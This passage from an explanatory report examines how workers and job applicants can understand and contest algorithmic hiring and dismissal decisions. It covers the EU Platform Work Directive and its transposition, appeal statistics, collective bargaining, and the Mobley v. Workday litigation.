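Vendors object that disclosure would give away their trade secrets. This is a reasonable objection to disclosing a formula that competitors could copy, but not to disclosing Priya's employment dates, which the vendor didn't create. In the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The Houston judge suggested keeping the secrets protected but stopping the district from using the scores. Stewart's test would avoid much of the conflict, because Maria would see only results.

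Employers also worry that people who know how a system works will game it. This is a real danger when applicants can alter information that nobody checks, such as the keywords in a CV, but it is much smaller when the employer can verify the information. For example, a worker who did no training would not benefit from knowing that the system excuses training time, because the roster would show that they did none. A dismissed worker also cannot change last month's pick rate.

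Stewart would limit each person to 50 tests per decision, which is too few to reconstruct a complicated system. But many rejected applicants could pool their results, so the proposal also caps each person at ten tests a month across all their applications. That cap makes it hard to use the 50 tests. Even a standard set of tests for bias would take 10 to 15, which may be more than Maria could run in a month.

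An employer could cheat by programming its system to ignore names and graduation years during a test but not during real screening. Stewart compares this to fraud in emissions testing and recommends unannounced inspections.

### When knowing is not enough

A more basic objection is that an explanation changes little if the person who receives it has no power. Stewart's analysis supports this, since even someone with good evidence needs somewhere to take her complaint, standards for judging it and a remedy if she wins. An American at-will employee may learn exactly why software recommended her dismissal and still have no right to keep her job.

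Information can give workers power when they pool it. One driver's payment records reveal little about how Uber sets pay, but researchers who combined the records of many British drivers showed that the company's median share of fares had risen.

*Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in March 2026, recommends that companies keep a public register of every algorithm that affects how they manage workers. The register would explain in plain language what each system is for, whether its output is advisory or decisive, where its data come from and how important each input is. It would also describe the training and authority of the people who oversee the system. Privacy International calls transparency necessary but no "silver bullet", and regards collective bargaining as an important way to use the information.

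A register wouldn't reveal an error in one worker's record, so workers would still need access to their own data. But it could expose a missing input before anyone lost her job. If the warehouse's register listed picks per hour as the only input to dismissal warnings, a union representative who had worked on the floor would probably ask what happens to people who spend their shifts training newcomers.

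## Challenging a decision and getting it reversed

To get her job back, the warehouse worker needs contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. Knowing that the software ignored her training duties would not be enough. An appeal form doesn't guarantee contestability, because a challenge has several steps and can fail at any of them.

To challenge a decision, a worker or job applicant first has to know that it was made. A dismissed worker at least knows that she has lost her job, but an applicant who never hears back may not know that a system has rejected her. Either one then needs to know the grounds for the decision, so that she can tell which facts matter. Next, she has to submit facts that the system lacked, which she can't do if the form accepts only "illness" and "equipment failure" as excuses, or if it asks her to attach a roster that only her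 employer has.

Someone with the authority to reverse the decision then has to consider what the worker sent. Their answer should give reasons, so that she can see whether they checked the roster and what she would have to dispute before a tribunal. If she wins, the employer has to reinstate or compensate her and correct the system, which will otherwise flag the next person who trains newcomers.

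One bad step can cancel the benefit of several good ones. Suppose 95% of wrongly dismissed workers get through each of four steps: learning of the decision, getting the grounds, reaching a reviewer with authority, and receiving a remedy after winning. But a badly designed form lets only 20% submit the decisive fact. About 16% would then get their jobs back (0.95⁴ × 0.2). Perfecting the other four steps would raise that to only 20%, while a form that let 40% submit the fact would raise it to 33%.

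Many laws cover only some of the steps needed to challenge a decision and get it reversed. California's SB 947, for example, entitles some dismissed employees to a notice and a description of their data, but does not require anyone to consider their response.

### What a right to contest can contain

The legal scholars Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that American law should let individuals contest AI decisions, including those of private companies. American proposals at the time relied mostly on system-wide measures, such as audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban want an individual right as well.

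They classify rights to contest by whether the right is a detailed rule or a general standard, and by whether it entitles people only to a procedure or also to a particular result. The table applies these distinctions to the warehouse.

| | Procedure only | Procedure and a right to a result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The employer must answer an appeal within 14 days | The employer must also reinstate anyone whose output fell because of assigned training |
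| Standard | The employer must review appeals fairly | The employer must also have a good reason for any dismissal |

A rule that an employer must answer a challenge by a deadline is easy to check, but a form letter sent on time would satisfy it. A standard, such as a duty to review decisions fairly, can cover an excuse that nobody foresaw. This matters most to workers in unusual circumstances, though they may have to go to court to find out what "fairly" means. If workers have a right only to a procedure, and not to limits on the grounds for dismissal, even a prompt and careful reply may confirm that the company can dismiss anyone who is below target for three weeks.

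Kaminski and Urban examine four existing procedures. Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions but gives little detail about how. The American Fair Credit Billing Act, which covers disputed credit card charges, is much more specific. It sets deadlines and lets customers withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates.

Dismissed workers usually lose their income first and appeal afterwards. A slow appeal saves the employer wages, while the worker may have to take another job before she gets an answer. If the employer had to keep paying her until it answered, it would have a reason to hurry. But it would also pay some people whose dismissals were justified, so limiting the pay to two or three weeks might be a reasonable compromise.

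### Appeals and perceived fairness

An experiment with 267 people recruited online suggests that an appeal makes an automated process seem fairer. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), participants read about Kim, whose loan application a bank had rejected. Some versions explained how much each fact about Kim had counted and what would have changed the result. Some said the process was fully automated, and others said a bank employee checked decisions when the system's confidence was low.

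The appeal also had three versions. In one, Kim couldn't contest the decision. In another, Kim could object and provide new information, which the same process would then assess. In the third, a different person would make a new decision using the information Kim had already provided.

Contestability accounted for about 14% of the variation in ratings of procedural fairness, after allowing for the other features, and the two kinds of appeal had similar effects. Explanations made participants think the bank had informed Kim better. Human oversight had practically no effect on ratings of procedural fairness (*p* = 0.95). In a further analysis, the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one.

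Most of the benefit of an appeal came from one of the seven procedural fairness questions, the one about whether Kim could get the decision corrected. Participants who had just read about an appeal naturally rated this higher. Even the versions with an appeal scored below zero, on a scale from −3 to 3, on the questions about having a say and influencing the outcome.

| Version | Kim had a say | Kim could influence the outcome |
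|---|---|---|
| No appeal | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| New information, same process | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| New person, same information | −0.65 | −1.30 |

Neither appeal would have helped the warehouse worker much. If she told the same system about the two newcomers, it couldn't use that information, and a new human reviewer who saw only her pick rate would have no reason to disagree with its decision. She needs to give new information to someone who can act on it, which the experiment didn't test.

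The result for human oversight is also limited, because the employee checked only some decisions and participants may have doubted that anyone had looked at Kim's. In their comments, 75 of the 267 asked for more human involvement. In Wang and colleagues' newer experiment, by contrast, job seekers strongly preferred systems in which a person decides and also valued a second look after a rejection.

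Nobody in either experiment appealed a decision. Both experiments show that people like the prospect of an appeal, but an employer could offer appeals without ever reversing a decision.

### Europe's rules for platform workers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), or Platform Work Directive, is the most comprehensive statute on challenging automated decisions at work. It covers people who get work through platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo, and its rules on software protect self-employed workers as well as employees. These rules apply to significant decisions that software makes or supports, so a platform can't avoid them by saying its software only assists with decisions.

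Suppose a food delivery platform closes a courier's account on 1 March because his phone's location shows that he marked 12 orders as delivered a street away from the customers. In fact, roadworks had closed the customers' street, so they had come to the corner to collect their food.

Under the Directive, a human must make the decision to close his account, and the platform must give him written reasons by the day the closure takes effect. He can also discuss the facts and reasons with a contact person. If he or his representative asks for a review, the platform must send a specific, substantiated written reply within two weeks.

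If the closure infringed his rights, the platform must correct the decision or, if that is not possible, offer him adequate compensation. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. On paper, the Directive therefore covers almost every step of a challenge.

Several other provisions address weaknesses of human review. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, with the training and authority to override the systems' decisions. These people are protected from dismissal and discipline for doing this work, which would help a reviewer who worries about reversing too many decisions. Courts can order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential evidence. If a courier shows facts suggesting that the platform dropped him for using his rights, the platform must prove it had another reason.

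The text doesn't require anyone to ask the courier about the 12 orders before closing his account, so he may first mention the roadworks after he has already lost his income. The contact person must have enough authority to discuss and clarify the decision, but not necessarily to reverse it. The text also doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who closed the account.

The platform has two weeks from the request to reply, but it must correct a wrongful decision within two weeks of making it, so the deadline for correction can pass before the reply is due. If the courier asks for a review on 10 March, the reply is due by 24 March, but the rule, read literally, requires the platform to reopen his account by 15 March. A national law could fix this by also setting a short deadline for reopening an account after a successful review.

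A courier who gets his account back on 24 March has still lost more than three weeks' income. The Directive's article on review mentions compensation only when the platform can't correct the decision. Another article gives workers a right to redress, including compensation, when a platform infringes their rights under the Directive, but the courier might have to bring a legal claim to get it.

More basically, the platform has to reverse only a decision that "infringes the rights" of the worker. The Directive doesn't list acceptable reasons for closing an account. If the platform's terms allow closure whenever locations don't match, the platform may argue that it applied them correctly and infringed no right. In Kaminski and Urban's terms, the courier has a strong right to a procedure and a weaker right to a result. If he is an employee, he can also rely on national dismissal law, which the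 Directive leaves in place.

The right to a review excludes self-employed people who count as business users under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms. That regulation has its own complaints procedure. The Directive covers only platform work, so it wouldn't normally help someone with an ordinary warehouse job.

### Which countries have adopted the Directive

Member states had to write the Directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the Directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status.

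The largest economies other than Italy are late. France's labour minister had said beforehand that the country would miss the deadline, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026). They count eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. In Germany, the chamber that represents the states asked the federal government on 25 September to present a bill, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

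The delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it. A courier in Milan can therefore have rights that a courier for the same platform in Paris still lacks. The Paris courier can use the GDPR, but its right to contest covers only fully automated decisions.

On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to adopt the Directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can also take governments that adopt it late to court. In 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for adopting a directive on whistle-blowers late, as Simet and Bacciarelli point out. But fines go to the EU, so a courier who loses his account during the delay receives nothing from them.

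Adopting the Directive may not improve every worker's position either. Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws when they adopt it (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Under its own terms, the Directive isn't a valid reason to reduce workers' existing protection, so unions could challenge such changes.

### What reversal rates show

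Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, surveyed platform workers in Texas about losing access to their accounts. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. That works out to roughly 15 in every 100 workers losing access to their work over something they turned out not to have done.

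These figures raise doubts about the quality of the original decisions, but they don't show how many workers appealed or how long they went without income. People who lost their accounts for good may also have left platform work, and a survey of current workers would miss them, so the share cleared among everyone deactivated could be lower.

Even complete statistics on appeals can mislead. The table shows three imaginary platforms that each deactivate 1,000 workers a year. To keep the example simple, no platform reverses a justified deactivation.

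| | Platform A | Platform B | Platform C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful deactivations | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Appeals | 40 | 40 | 200 |
| Appeals by wrongly deactivated workers | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Reversals | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of appeals reversed | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Wrongly deactivated workers who stay locked out | 0 | 180 | 180 |

Platforms A and B would publish identical figures, even though A has corrected all its mistakes and B has missed nine-tenths of its own. At Platform C, every wrongly deactivated worker appealed and reviewers rejected most of their appeals, yet the resulting low reversal rate could suggest that the platform's original decisions were good.

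To tell these platforms apart, a regulator could investigate a random sample of deactivations, including those that nobody appealed. Among 100 unappealed deactivations, it would expect to find no mistakes at A and about 19 at B. It would also need to recheck rejected appeals, because all of C's remaining mistakes are among them.

Workers who have been wronged may have good reasons not to appeal. Suppose an appeal takes a courier ten hours, in which he could earn €120 elsewhere, and getting his account back is worth €1,000 to him. If he thinks he has a 10% chance of winning, he can expect to gain €100, so he is better off finding other work. At a 50% chance, he should appeal. A platform that rejects nearly every appeal can therefore receive very few, and present the low number as evidence that workers are satisfied.

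Appeal statistics also don't count people who keep their accounts by putting up with bad conditions. Simet and Bacciarelli report that, in research across a dozen countries, drivers said they had accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. A quick and reliable appeal might have made refusing easier.

### Challenging the rule itself

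Many people want to contest more than errors about themselves. Before their main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people what they would contest about an automated loan refusal. Twenty-eight mentioned the factors behind the decision or their weights, and ten mentioned the use of AI at all. Yurrita (2023) argues in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that people therefore need explanations of why an organisation developed and introduced a system, as well as of its result.

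An individual appeal is poorly suited to such complaints. The reviewer who reinstates the warehouse worker probably can't change the dismissal rule for every site. Workers have a better chance of changing the rule if they act together.

In unionised American workplaces, the union can usually take a dismissal to an independent arbitrator through a grievance procedure. If the contract requires just cause for dismissal and the arbitrator finds none, the arbitrator can order reinstatement with back pay. Many appeal procedures do not give workers this right to have an unjustified decision reversed. The union also knows how such cases work and pays much of the cost, but a worker depends on its willingness to take her case.

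Unlike arbitration, a works council can act before the harm occurs. Works councils are elected to represent a company's staff and are common in continental Europe. If a German company has one, the Works Constitution Act makes a dismissal void unless the employer consulted the council first. The council usually can't block a dismissal, but one of its members may know that the worker had been training newcomers. The council also has a say in whether and how the employer introduces technology that monitors performance.

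The Platform Work Directive uses a similar approach for platforms that employ their workers. These platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing an automated system or changing it substantially, and assess the system's effects with them at least every two years. The representatives can call in an expert, and the platform must pay the expert's reasonable fees if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Platforms must also give workers a private channel for contacting each other. Couriers could use it to find out that several of them had lost their accounts because of the same roadworks.

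A union can also negotiate limits on what the software may do. An agreement might bar the employer from firing a worker over output figures until her supervisor has asked for her account and checked the roster. That would restore the norm the warehouse lost and protect people who would never file an appeal. But most workers in many countries have no union or works council, and job applicants have nobody to bargain for them.

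*Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes a right for people affected by an AI system to contest it as a group. The right could also cover job applicants, if lawmakers found a workable way to decide who may represent people who have never met.

### Mobley v. Workday

For now, American applicants who want to act together mostly have to sue. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, against a software company whose products more than 11,500 organisations use. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026).

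In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people to bring the age claim together, but each person has to sign up, and more than 15,000 have. The plaintiffs now also want the court to certify nationwide classes. A class action for damages normally includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out, so it would help applicants who have never heard of the case. Workday says the classes would include "millions of applicants".

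Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports from the filings that Workday opposed the classes on 10 November 2026 and asked the court to break up the age group. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters at hundreds of employers made those decisions after switching on and configuring the tools in different ways, so a court would have to examine each job separately.

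If the court accepts this, the vendor and the employers can each say the other is responsible, as in the SCHUFA case, and an applicant who applied to 100 employers would have to bring 100 claims. But Workday has a point about the differences between employers, since a tool's output may have determined the result at one company and gone unread at another.

Workday also argues that for most of the 15,000 people there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored or ranked them, and it wants the court to end their joint claim for that reason. Workday may be right about the evidence, but applicants can rarely find out whether software scored them, which is the first step in challenging a decision. A law that required employers to tell applicants when software had scored them would settle much of this dispute.

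The plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday also argues that this suggests its software made no difference. The comparison is weak because people join a lawsuit about rejection after employers have rejected them, so they would report rejections from both groups whether or not the software was biased. A useful test would compare how often similar applicants succeeded at each kind of employer. The plaintiffs' evidence has gaps too. Workday says that their expert didn't analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on whether the software caused the rejections.

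The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and has not yet ruled on Workday's arguments. Even if the plaintiffs eventually win, nobody will get the job they applied for years ago. The plaintiffs could get money, and the judgment or a settlement could change the tools for later applicants. As in the Italian couriers' cases, an applicant whom the software misjudged only because of an unusual career would have no claim.

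### People who never appeal

Binns's worry about uneven human review applies to appeals too, since they favor people who write well, know the procedure, and have the time and some savings to live on. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for the ability of elites to avoid automated decisions and get personal treatment instead. One of Levesque's examples is content moderation, where platforms judge most users in bulk and reserve human review for a select few. Something similar could happen at work if a company's software engineers could phone someone about a low rating while its warehouse staff had to fill in a form.

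Employers and legislators can reduce this burden by letting a union or another representative file the appeal, as the Directive does, and by accepting an explanation by phone or in the worker's own language. For the most serious decisions, it is better to remove the need to appeal. If every worker gets a hearing before dismissal, the outcome depends less on who knows how to complain. These hearings cost more than appeals because the employer has to hold one for everyone facing dismissal.

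Critics also object that an appeal corrects one result but leaves the rule in place. Suppose a company's rule wrongly dismisses 400 workers because they were training newcomers. A hundred of them appeal, and all win. Unless somebody notices what those cases have in common, the rule will dismiss another 400 workers next year.

But without those appeals the company might never learn that the rule was faulty. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which discusses government systems, argues that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors throughout a system. To benefit from this, an employer has to record why each appeal succeeded and send the reasons to whoever maintains the software. If the reviewer only ticks "reversed", the company will know that it made 100 mistakes but not that the same faulty rule caused them all.

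Correcting the rule would protect next year's trainers, but it wouldn't help the 300 who never appealed. The Directive has the same limitation, since it requires a platform to prevent similar decisions "in the future" but doesn't mention those already made. A stronger law would make the company look for other people harmed by the same fault. After the first few successful appeals, the company could compare all its recent dismissals with the training rosters and offer the other wrongly dismissed workers their jobs back. At sites that kept no rosters, it would have to contact everyone dismissed under the rule and ask what had happened.
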